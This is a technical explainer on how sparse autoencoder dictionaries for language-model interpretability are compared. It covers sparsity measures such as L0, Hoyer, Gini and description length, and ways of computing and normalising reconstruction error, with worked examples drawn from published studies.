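# Ranking sparse dictionaries by sparsity and reconstruction error

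## Sparse dictionaries and the two numbers that rank them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set called the dictionary. Ideally, each direction corresponds to something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script or a reference to a court case. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs.

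Training runs with different settings produce different dictionaries, and researchers need a way to choose between them. Nobody knows which directions a real language model uses, so researchers can't check a dictionary against the correct ones. Most instead compare two numbers: the average number of directions a reconstruction uses, and the reconstruction's distance from the original. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) observe in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for such dictionaries, that researchers typically present the trade-off between these two numbers as the main result for a new design.

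### What an activation holds

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it turns each token into a list of numbers called an activation. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the list that each layer passes to the next has 512 entries, so an activation is a point in a 512-dimensional space.

Inside a layer, each entry of an activation is the output of a single unit, or neuron. Activations are hard to interpret one entry at a time because many neurons do not track a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept monosemantic.

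A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, under which the model represents more concepts, or features, than it has neurons and gives each feature its own direction in the space. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. Any further direction must overlap with some of the others, so a reading of one feature also includes traces of the features it overlaps with. This causes little error as long as few features are present at once, and many features are rare. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a dedicated direction for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their training text.

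Recovering many quantities from fewer numbers is impossible in general, but it can be done when enough of them are zero. For example, three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can represent three features with two numbers, where each feature has a strength of zero or more. If only one or two features are present, the resulting point determines which ones and how strong they are, because every point in the plane other than the origin lies either on one of the three directions or between exactly one pair of them. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were present.

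Superposition remains a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models really consist of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact.

### Encoding and decoding

Write *x* for an activation with *n* entries and *M* for the width of the dictionary. The autoencoder has one hidden layer of *M* units, the latents, and works in two steps:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

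$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The first line, the encoder, subtracts a fixed offset from the activation, then multiplies by a matrix to get one score per latent. The score measures how far the activation points in the direction that the latent detects. A bias shifts each score, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. A latent is active if the resulting value $f_i(x)$ is positive, and this value is its strength. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each latent's direction $d_i$ by its strength, adds up the results and puts the offset back. The directions are the columns of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, and together they make up the dictionary.

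The width usually exceeds *n*, since the point is to find more features than there are neurons. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents. They also let the encoder and decoder matrices differ, because they found that the encoder directions of similar latents tilt away from each other, which reduces confusion between the latents. The other early paper on the method, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), mostly used a single matrix for both the encoder and decoder.

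Training adjusts the matrices and biases to lower a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty *S*, which grows as the latents become more active, multiplied by a weight λ called the sparsity coefficient. Both 2023 papers used the L1 norm for *S*, which here is the sum of the latents' strengths. A count of active latents would match the goal better, but a count changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, so both teams fixed the length of the directions at one. Later designs change the penalty, the activation function or both.

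### Why sparsity and fidelity pull apart

Two quantities describe the finished autoencoder, and lower is better for both. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared error of the reconstructions divided by the error of always guessing the mean activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess.

With a given dictionary, the best sum of 41 directions is at least as close to the activation as the best sum of 40, because the extra direction can always have a strength of zero. Allowing more active latents therefore never raises the smallest achievable error. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty relative to the error. At λ = 0 only the error counts. At a very high λ the loss is lowest when every latent is off, in which case the decoder returns its offset for every token and the FVU is at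 best 1. Trained autoencoders do not always find the best sum, so on real curves the error can sometimes rise as more latents become active.

The case for sparsity as a sign of quality came mainly from theory. If models can store features in superposition only because few are present at a time, a dictionary of the real features should need only a few per token. Bricken and colleagues add that the features already found in language models look very sparse, and cite an old conjecture that many natural variables are sparse. Sparsity also has a practical benefit, since a person can look through 40 active latents but not 4,000.

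Fidelity matters because a dictionary cannot explain what its reconstructions leave out. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 25 to 40. By that measure, the reconstructions left out much of what the later layers rely on.

Neither sparsity nor reconstruction error is a useful measure by itself. A dictionary with two latents for each neuron, one for positive values and one for negative, reconstructs every activation perfectly and reveals nothing new. An autoencoder whose latents never fire has an L0 of zero. Even the two measures together can mislead if the width is free to grow. Karvonen and colleagues imagine an infinitely wide autoencoder with an L0 of 1, which could in principle hold a separate latent for every possible activation. It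 would score perfectly on both measures but would only be a lookup table. They regard a good trade-off as necessary but not sufficient for a good dictionary. The example seems to support this, so the two measures can be used to reject a dictionary of a given width but not to confirm that it is good.

### From sparse coding to the 2023 plots

In the 1990s, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that the visual cortex represents images as sums of a few elements from an overcomplete set, meaning one with more elements than the data have dimensions. They learned such sets by minimising reconstruction error plus a weighted sparsity penalty, the same form of loss as above. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking Features out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the idea to neural networks. They reasoned that if features are sparse, sparse coding may recover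 them, and chose an autoencoder with an L1 penalty as one of the simplest and most scalable ways to do this.

Classical methods search for the best strengths separately for every data point, while an autoencoder computes them in a single pass. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods before choosing the autoencoder, partly because it can handle billions of activations and partly because they worried that a stronger search might recover features that the language model, which has no such search procedure, could not extract from its own activations.

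Towards Monosemanticity first tried to rank dictionaries by a single number, the total information in the autoencoder and the data taken together. This number did not track how interpretable the latents seemed. Runs with hundreds of active latents and a low error could score better than sparser ones. The paper instead relied on a mixture of manual inspection, reconstruction error, statistics on how often latents fire, and toy models in which the right answer was known, and it stated that no satisfactory metric had been found. It plots sparsity against fidelity in an appendix, as an aid to choosing training settings.

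Both 2023 papers contain such a plot. Bricken and colleagues plot L0 against the language model's prediction loss when the reconstructions replace the real activations. Along each line, λ is fixed and the width varies. Cunningham and colleagues plot the average number of active latents against the fraction of variance unexplained, and λ varies along each curve. Most later comparisons also vary λ, like Cunningham's, though many still use prediction loss to measure fidelity.

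Cunningham and colleagues also noticed that their curve was smooth, with no "knee" where the error suddenly starts to climb. A knee would have suggested a natural number of active latents. They took its absence as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations, but warned that confirming this would take many more experiments. If they are right, researchers can use the plot to compare curves, but it gives them no reason to choose a particular point on one.

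### How researchers draw one curve

To make a curve, a researcher fixes the language model, layer and width, then trains several autoencoders that differ only in λ. The researcher then runs the language model on held-out text, passes the activations through each autoencoder, and records its L0 and error. Each autoencoder requires a full training run and gives one point, and joining the points gives the curve.

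The horizontal axis shows L0 rather than λ because λ values are hard to compare across set-ups. For instance, multiplying all activations by ten increases the squared error a hundredfold but an L1 penalty only tenfold, so the same λ has a tenth of its former effect.

In *Learning to Read Out* (October 2026), He, Shen and colleagues trained dictionaries of width 8,192 on Pythia-160M at five values of λ. As λ rose from 0.4 to 1.8, L0 fell about sevenfold, from about 160 to about 23, while the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) nearly doubled, from 0.25 to 0.47.

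Earlier fits at λ = 0.3, which lacked one auxiliary term in the loss, extend the curve at its dense end, with an L0 of about 204 and 0.776 of the variance explained. Going from 204 active latents to 160 reduced the variance explained by less than 0.03, whereas going from 160 to 23 reduced it by 0.22. The drop per active latent removed was two to three times as large in the sparser range. The curve is meaningful only at a fixed width, because changing the width can change both numbers. At the same λ of 0.3, a dictionary three times as wide had an L0 of about 287 and explained 0.92 of the variance.

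This sweep shows the trade-off well, but its errors are a poor guide to those of an ordinary SAE. He and colleagues were studying how a model's output weights develop during training, so their dictionaries reconstruct rows of the unembedding matrix instead of activations. This matrix turns the model's final hidden state into a score for each token, and they took its rows from 32 points in training. They also evaluated the dictionaries on the same rows used to fit them, with no held-out data.

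### When one dictionary beats another

Suppose we have three dictionaries of equal width, with invented scores. Dictionary A has an L0 of 40 and an FVU of 0.20, B has 80 and 0.20, and C has 60 and 0.15. A is better than B because it has the same error with half as many active latents. C is better than B on both numbers. Neither A nor C is better overall, since A is sparser and C is more accurate, and the plot doesn't determine how much accuracy is worth 20 more active latents.

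One dictionary dominates another if it is at least as good on both numbers and better on one. The frontier is the curve of the best reconstruction found at each level of sparsity, and no dictionary on it dominates another. Here A and C lie on the frontier and B does not. Researchers also use "frontier" for the best curve they could get from a single method. A lower frontier is better when the vertical axis shows FVU, and a higher one is better when it shows variance explained.

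A Pareto improvement is a change that gives better reconstruction at every level of sparsity compared. A single pair of dictionaries cannot show this, because the claim is about whole curves. If A comes from an old method and C from a new one, C might be progress or might only be a denser setting of the same trade-off. The new method is better at an L0 of 60 if the old method's error there is 0.17, but worse if it is 0.14. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise anyone proposing a new method to train several autoencoders with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable baselines.

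In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues trained families of autoencoders at different λ on three language models to compare a new encoder with the old one. The new encoder had higher fidelity at the same L0 at every site they tested. In typical settings, it needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. Some of the individual curves were ragged, with fidelity falling at points where L0 rose, which they attributed to difficulties in training. If two curves cross, each method is better over part of the range, and neither is a Pareto improvement on the other.

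## Counting active latents and other ways to measure sparsity

Two dictionaries with the same L0 can differ greatly in how the number of active latents varies between tokens, which latents fire most, and how strong the active latents are.

### The average and its spread across tokens

Write $\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$ for the number of latents with a positive strength on the activation *x*. L0 is the mean of this number over many tokens:

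$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x \lVert f(x)\rVert_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the firing frequency of latent *i*, the share of tokens on which it is active. The second step holds because each latent adds one to the count on tokens where it fires and zero on all others. Dividing L0 by the width *M* gives the average firing frequency. For example, in a dictionary with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, the average latent fires on 0.26% of tokens.

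In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) averaged the number of active latents per token over 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, leaving out padding and the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. The paper introduced the JumpReLU autoencoder, in which a latent stays at zero unless its score passes a learned threshold.

Mean L0 doesn't show how the number of active latents varies across tokens. A dictionary that uses 50 latents on every token has the same mean L0 as one that uses 10 on half of the tokens and 90 on the rest. The uneven dictionary may well be better, since some tokens plausibly carry more information than others. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders, which keep exactly *k* latents on every token. They think this is probably suboptimal and would rather constrain only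 the average number.

### Weak activations

L0 counts the latents that are active on a token, regardless of how strongly each is active. Suppose ten latents are active, one with a strength of 10 and nine with a strength of 0.1. If their directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, the nine weak latents supply 0.09 of a total squared length of 100.09, which is less than a thousandth. Switching them off would hardly change the reconstruction, but L0 would fall from 10 to 1. An encoder that lets many weak activations through can therefore have a much higher L0 than one that blocks them, at almost the same error.

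In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, which covers fifteen measures from signal processing, Hurley and Rickard (2008) consider L0 unsuitable for most practical purposes for this reason, and completely inappropriate for noisy data. One remedy is to count only the latents above a small threshold, but then the result depends on the threshold.

One reason to count weak activations anyway is that a person reading the reconstruction has to explain them or decide to disregard them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a 2025 update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, mention weak activations that don't seem interpretable as one of the flaws of current SAEs.

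### Measures that take strength into account

Let $c_1, \dots, c_N$ be the strengths of the latents on one token. L1 is their sum, and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. The squared ratio (L1/L2)² measures the effective number of active latents, because it equals $K$ when $K$ latents are equally strong and the rest are off. In the example above, L1 is 10.9 and the square of L2 is 100.09, so the effective number is 118.81/100.09, or about 1.19. Gao and colleagues used the same ratio to compute the effective number of output tokens whose scores change when they switch off a single latent.

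The Hoyer index puts the ratio on a scale from 0, when all strengths are equal, to 1, when only one is above zero:

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{N} - L_1/L_2}{\sqrt{N} - 1}$$

Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, used this measure in a method that splits a data table into two smaller non-negative tables. The user sets the sparseness of each smaller table in advance.

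The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures how unequally wealth is distributed. Sort the strengths from the smallest, $c_{(1)}$, to the largest, $c_{(N)}$. Then

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(k)}}{L_1}\cdot\frac{N-k+\tfrac12}{N}$$

This measure is 0 when all strengths are equal. When a single latent has all the strength, it is 1 − 1/*N*, which is close to 1 for a large dictionary.

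The table below compares two sets of ten strengths with the same L1. For the Hoyer and Gini indices, higher means sparser.

| Measure | One of 10, nine of 0.1 | Ten of 1.09 | Unchanged if all strengths double? | Can gradient descent use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 10 | 10 | Yes | Not directly |
| L1 | 10.9 | 10.9 | No | Yes |
| (L1/L2)² | 1.19 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Hoyer | 0.96 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
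| Gini | 0.82 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The two sets have the same L0 and L1, even though nearly all the activation in one set comes from a single latent, while in the other it is spread evenly. The other three measures clearly distinguish the two sets.

Although L0 changes only in jumps, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on it by estimating the slope of its average. In *DeepHoyer*, Yang, Wen and Li (2019) trained image classifiers with (L1/L2)² as a penalty on the weights. Minimising this penalty pushes values below L2²/L1 towards zero and values above it away from zero. In the example the cut-off is about 9.2, so the nine weak strengths would shrink and the strong one would grow, whereas an L1 penalty would push all ten down at the same rate. Yang and colleagues reduced the number of non-zero weights in a small digit classifier by a factor of 54.5 without losing accuracy. Because they were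 pruning weights, their result shows that the ratio is trainable but not that it would improve a dictionary.

Hurley and Rickard judged their fifteen measures by six criteria. One is that moving some strength from a strong entry to a weak one should lower the sparsity. The Gini index met all six criteria, the Hoyer index five, L0 two and L1 one. The Hoyer index failed only "cloning", which requires a list's sparsity to stay the same when a copy of the list is appended to it. *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls this property inessential. For dictionaries it even seems undesirable, since a second copy of every latent would give a person twice as many to read.

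Unlike the L1 penalty and the measures based on strength, L0 does not depend on the lengths of the directions, an advantage that these criteria do not cover. In the example, making the strong latent's direction 100 times longer and its strength 100 times smaller gives ten strengths of 0.1, which raises the effective number from 1.19 to 10 while L0 stays at 10. If the directions differ in length, each strength must be multiplied by the length of its direction before the measures based on strength are computed.

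The Hoyer and Gini indices also depend on the dictionary's width. If 65 equally strong latents are active, the Gini index is 0.9974 in a dictionary of 25,000 latents and 0.9987 in one of 50,000, although a reader has 65 latents to inspect in both cases. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses the Hoyer index because rescaling does not affect it, but acknowledges that the index arguably measures skewness instead of sparsity.

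### Frequently firing latents

L0 is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, so a few latents that fire very often can account for much of it. When L0 is large relative to the number of latents, some latents must fire often. For example, Gao and colleagues trained one autoencoder with 2,048 latents and 512 active per token, so its average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens. But latents that fire often also appear in much sparser dictionaries.

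In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. In the dictionaries compared here, which had an L0 below 100, fewer than 0.06% of the latents fired on more than 10% of tokens. However, 0.06% of the dictionary is still 78 latents, and each latent that fires this often adds between 0.1 and 1 to L0. At an L0 of 100, those 78 latents could therefore supply anything from 8% to 78% of the activity. This mostly affects dictionaries with a higher L0, because the proportion of frequent latents fell close to zero in the sparsest ones.

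Latents that fire frequently tended to be harder to interpret, and a random sample can easily miss them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a language model to score the interpretability of 1,000 latents per dictionary. If 0.06% of the latents fire frequently, a random sample of that size contains fewer than one of them on average. Smith and colleagues argue that the usual average over randomly chosen latents can mislead for this reason, and they explore weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

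Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether latents that fire often are a by-product of training. They call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. They took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace that its dense latents span, removed it from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared again. The result was the same at widths of 16,384 and 32,768. This is good evidence that the dense latents reflect something in the model's activations.

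Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's strength cannot be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that the two latents in a pair never fire together. Such a quantity therefore adds almost 1 to L0 if it is present on almost every token, even if it barely distinguishes one token from another.

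Sun and colleagues identified what some of the dense latents do. Some follow a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or text, some are linked to how uncertain the model's next-token prediction is, and some promote words that begin with a certain letter. At layer 25, they counted 21 dense latents of the letter type, a fifth of the dense latents there. That implies about 105 dense latents in the layer, which together add at least 10 to L0.

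Whether to remove dense latents is disputed. Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith (2025), in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, changed the sparsity penalty to discourage them. A reader objected in the comments that the latents might be the axes of a subspace the model constantly uses. If so, splitting them up could raise interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's own features. The retraining experiment partly supports this objection. However, Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The workshop paper also found that training from a different random start gives the same dense subspace but different latents within it, so even where the subspace is real, the individual directions may not be the ones the model uses.

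Frequent latents also take up a large share of the total strength. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs with between 4,000 and 128,000 latents. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the total strength on a token, and in some SAEs they supplied over 30%. On GPT-2 Small, SAEs with lower L0 were more dominated by a few latents in 17 of 18 combinations of width and design. The most dominant latents were also less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. Zhang and Wang ask whether pressure for sparsity splits activations into finer units or mainly silences weak latents while a few strong ones take over. If it mainly silences weak latents, part of the fall in L0 along a frontier does not make the dictionary more readable.

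### Description length

L0 rises by the same amount for every active latent, however predictable its firing is. A latent that fires on every token tells a reader nothing by firing. Information theory can take this into account. If a latent fires with probability *p*, reporting whether it fired takes on average at least

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. One latent that fires on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to L0 and takes 1 bit. Five hundred latents that each fire on one token in a thousand also add 0.5 to L0, but they take about 5.7 bits.

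Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing dictionaries by description length, the number of bits needed to send a model's activations using the autoencoder. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for each token, which latents are active and how strongly. The receiver adds up the corresponding directions. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, a formal version of Occam's razor, is to prefer the shortest adequate description. They call an SAE chosen this way an MDL-SAE.

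They give a rough upper bound on the description length per token:

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 M)$$

Encoding an active latent takes log₂ *M* bits to identify it among *M* latents and *B* bits to record its strength. For example, a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 has an L0 of 65, a width of 25,000 and *B* = 7. Each active latent takes 14.6 bits to identify and 7 bits for its strength, so 65 of them take about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 entries directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits.

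A one-hot code is the other extreme. It has a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, so its L0 is 1. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so picking out one such text takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues put the total at 13,993 bits. This appears to be a slip, since 13,993 is 7 times 1,999, whereas their formula adds the 7 bits and gives 2,006. With a total of 2,006 bits, the SAE still has the shortest description of the three, but its lead over the one-hot code is much smaller than with the published total.

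These totals leave out the bits needed to send the dictionary. For an ordinary SAE, this omission makes little difference. At 7 bits per entry, 25,000 directions take about 134 million bits, or 0.13 bits per token if the sender transmits a billion tokens. But a lookup table that stored every activation in the data would need a new direction for each token. Each direction takes 5,376 bits, as many as the activation itself, so the table would save nothing once the bits for the dictionary were included.

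If width and precision are fixed, the formula is L0 times a constant, so it ranks dictionaries exactly as L0 does. It can rank them differently when their widths differ, because doubling the width adds one bit per active latent. In the GPT-2 example, a dictionary of 50,000 latents has a shorter description only if it reaches the same error with an L0 of 62 or less, down from 65. The formula thus shows how much L0 must fall to offset a larger width, which the usual plot does not.

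The exact firing probabilities can matter even more than the width. Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with two features, A and B, each either present or absent. One dictionary has a latent for A and a latent for B, and both fire when both features are present. Another has three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "A and B", and at most one fires at a time. The reconstructions are identical, but the three-latent dictionary has the lower L0 if the features ever occur together, because it then uses one latent instead of two.

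Suppose that A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. The two-latent dictionary then has an L0 of 0.20 and a description length of 2*H*(0.1), or 0.94 bits. The result for the three-latent dictionary depends on how often the features coincide:

| A and B together | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
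| 1% of tokens (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Adding the extra latent lowers L0 in both rows. It lowers description length only when the features are strongly correlated, with the break-even point at about 2.5% of tokens. This matches the intuition that a combination should have its own latent only if it is too common to be a coincidence. Large dictionaries often contain many narrow versions of one feature, and choosing dictionaries for low L0 encourages this whether or not the narrower latents are useful.

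The result depends on coding each latent separately. A joint code could use the fact that only one of the three latents fires at a time. With the best joint code, both dictionaries take the same number of bits, 0.85 in the correlated case, because either dictionary's activations can be worked out from the other's. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify separate coding on the grounds that the dictionary should let people understand each latent without keeping track of all the others. This is reasonable, but it makes description length depend on an assumption about human readers as well as on information theory.

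Description lengths are comparable only between dictionaries with nearly the same reconstruction error. A dictionary whose latents are always off, for example, takes no bits per token. In the GPT-2 example, dropping each token's five weakest latents would save 108 bits per token but increase the error, and we can't tell from the bit count alone whether that is an improvement. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore set a tolerance for the error and look for the shortest description within it. They concede that their GPT-2 comparison is slightly unfair, because the SAE explains 93% of the variance while they treat the other two codes as lossless.

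They met the condition in an experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities to about the same mean squared error, 0.0150, and rounded the strengths to roughly 5 bits each, which changed the error by only about 0.0001. Descriptions were long both for narrow dictionaries with a high L0, whose latents resembled small spots, and for very wide ones with a low L0, whose latents resembled whole digits from the data. The dictionary with the shortest description had a width and L0 between these extremes, and its latents looked like pen strokes that could be reused in several digits.

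Minimising L0 at the same error would have selected the whole digits, so description length made the better choice here. But the judgement that strokes are the right parts was made by eye, on one small set of images. The method also takes a lot of compute, since finding one winner requires training a whole set of SAEs with matching errors. It gives a preferred L0 for a given error, whereas on a frontier plot every L0 counts as equally legitimate. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) rejects that assumption on other grounds.

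## How reconstruction error is calculated and normalised

The other axis of a frontier plot shows how far the reconstructions are from the original activations. Papers calculate this distance in several ways, often under the same name, so the same dictionary can explain 80% of the variance by one definition and 96% by another.

### Four measures

Write μ for the mean activation and 𝔼 for an average over tokens. In symbols, the mean squared error (MSE) and the FVU are

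$$\mathrm{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\mu\rVert_2^2}$$

The MSE is the squared difference between an activation and its reconstruction, summed over entries and averaged over tokens. Some training code averages over entries instead of summing, which makes the result 768 times smaller for GPT-2 Small.

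The denominator of the FVU is the total variance, which is the sum of the variances of all the entries. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data with known features, writes it in the equivalent form 𝔼‖x‖² − ‖μ‖². The fraction of variance explained is 1 − FVU, which is negative if the reconstructions are worse than always guessing the mean.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between an activation and its reconstruction:

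$$\cos(x,\hat{x}) = \frac{x\cdot\hat{x}}{\lVert x\rVert_2\,\lVert\hat{x}\rVert_2}$$

Cosine similarity ignores length. A reconstruction that points in the same direction as the activation but is half as long scores a perfect 1, although its squared error is a quarter of the activation's squared length. An L1 penalty tends to make reconstructions too short, and cosine similarity may not reflect this at all.

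### Why raw MSE does not carry over between layers

MSE depends on the scale of the activations, which differs widely within a single model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), who released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models as *Gemma Scope*, report that the lengths of raw activations can vary over multiple orders of magnitude between layers and sites. If one layer's activations are 100 times as long as another's, the same relative error gives an MSE 10,000 times as large. The blog post *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* shows that the average activation length and the spread of lengths also change from layer to layer in GPT-2 Small, with similar effects in LLaMA-2 and Gemma.

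The FVU avoids this problem because multiplying all activations by a constant scales its numerator and denominator by the same factor. In Gemma Scope, the FVU was roughly comparable across attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, the running total that each layer passes to the next. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, preferred explained variance to MSE for the same reason, and reported a score of 0.9978 on an image classifier. *FineScope* (2025) trains its autoencoders on an FVU-style loss to put errors at different layers on a common scale.

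Some layers are harder to reconstruct than others, even when their errors are on a common scale. An FVU of 0.1 at one layer and 0.2 at another may therefore reflect a difference in the activations rather than in the quality of the dictionaries.

### The baseline

The usual baseline for the FVU is the mean activation. Suppose the activations have a mean squared length of 100, the mean activation has a squared length of 80, and the MSE is 4. The total variance is 100 − 80 = 20, so the FVU is 4/20 = 0.2 and the dictionary explains 80% of the variance. Forgetting to subtract the mean would change the denominator to 100 and inflate the explained variance to 96%.

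The higher figure includes credit for reconstructing an offset that is the same on every token, which the decoder can supply without using any latents. Always predicting the mean would explain 0% of the variance by the first calculation and 80% by the second. Cosine similarity has a similar weakness. If every activation in this example has a length of 10, always predicting the mean gives an average cosine of 0.89.

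In a small experiment, Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research calculated variance explained without subtracting the mean, and he later published the scores before and after the correction. He had sorted activations from Pythia-70M into clusters and replaced each activation with its cluster's centre, which is roughly a dictionary with an L0 of 1. With 4,096 clusters, the correction lowered the variance explained from 0.889 to 0.857 at layer 3 and from 0.804 to 0.720 at layer 4.

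The unexplained fraction therefore grew by a factor of 1.29 at layer 3 and 1.43 at layer 4. The factors were the same with 16,384 clusters, as expected if only the denominator changed. These factors imply that the mean accounts for about 22% of the mean squared length at layer 3 and 30% at layer 4. Using the wrong baseline does not change the ranking of dictionaries within a layer, but distorts comparisons between layers and between papers that use different baselines.

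The mean can be computed over the whole dataset or over one batch. FineScope uses the batch mean, which lies closer to the activations in that batch than the true mean does. With *B* independent activations, the measured variance is therefore 1 − 1/*B* times the true variance on average. The reduction is negligible for a batch of 4,096 but is 10% for a batch of ten.

### The order of averaging

The standard FVU adds up the errors over all tokens, adds up the squared distances from the mean, and then divides. One can also divide first, token by token, and average the ratios:

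$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{per token}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x-\mu\rVert_2^2}\right]$$

If two tokens have squared distances from the mean of 100 and 1, and squared errors of 5 and 0.5, the ratio of sums is 5.5/101, or 0.054. The mean of the ratios is (0.05 + 0.5)/2, or 0.275, about five times as large. The token far from the mean determines almost all of the ratio of sums, whereas the mean of the ratios counts both tokens equally, so the poor relative fit on the token near the mean matters much more. A token that lies almost exactly at the mean can dominate the average, because its denominator is close to zero.

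Heimersheim found that the code of both SAEBench and SAELens, an open-source library for training and evaluating SAEs, averaged the ratios. He considered this less principled and could not think of a natural quantity that it measures. On a set of SAEs, he found that the two versions were approximately proportional, but the factor differed between layers 3 and 4.

Let *d* be a token's squared distance from the mean. If the error on a token does not depend on *d*, the per-token version of the normalised error is larger than the standard one by a factor of 𝔼[*d*] · 𝔼[1/*d*], which depends on the activations but not on the dictionary. Both versions would then rank dictionaries at one layer in the same order, provided that the researcher used the same version for all of them.

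Heimersheim mixed the two formulas in his clustering experiment. He scored his clusters with the ratio of sums but took the SAEs' per-token scores from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEBench results. In this comparison, clustering seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, and only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched it. After other researchers questioned the numbers, he recalculated everything with the standard formula. Clustering then explained 72–87% of the variance, which was comparable to basic SAEs but less than better ones. He withdrew the original claim and said he was in touch with SAEBench's developers about changing the formula or offering both.

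A third version calculates an FVU for each entry of the activation and averages over entries. Suppose one entry has a variance of 99 and an error of 1, and another has a variance of 1 and an error of 0.5. The standard FVU is 1.5/100, or 0.015, while the average over entries is 0.255. This version also depends on the choice of axes, so rotating the activations and reconstructions together would change the score even though every distance stayed the same.

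### Rescaling the activations first

Many researchers rescale activations before training, and some kinds of rescaling change the FVU. Lieberum and colleagues divided all activations at a site by one fixed number so that their mean squared length was 1. This let them reuse training settings across layers without changing the FVU or cosine similarity. On this scale, the MSE is relative to the error from always predicting zero, whereas the FVU is relative to the error from always predicting the mean. In the baseline example, the MSE would be 0.04 and the FVU 0.20.

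Gao and colleagues instead took each activation, subtracted the average of its own entries and divided it by its length, both before training and before computing errors. They then divided the MSE by the error of always predicting the mean activation, and called the result normalised MSE.

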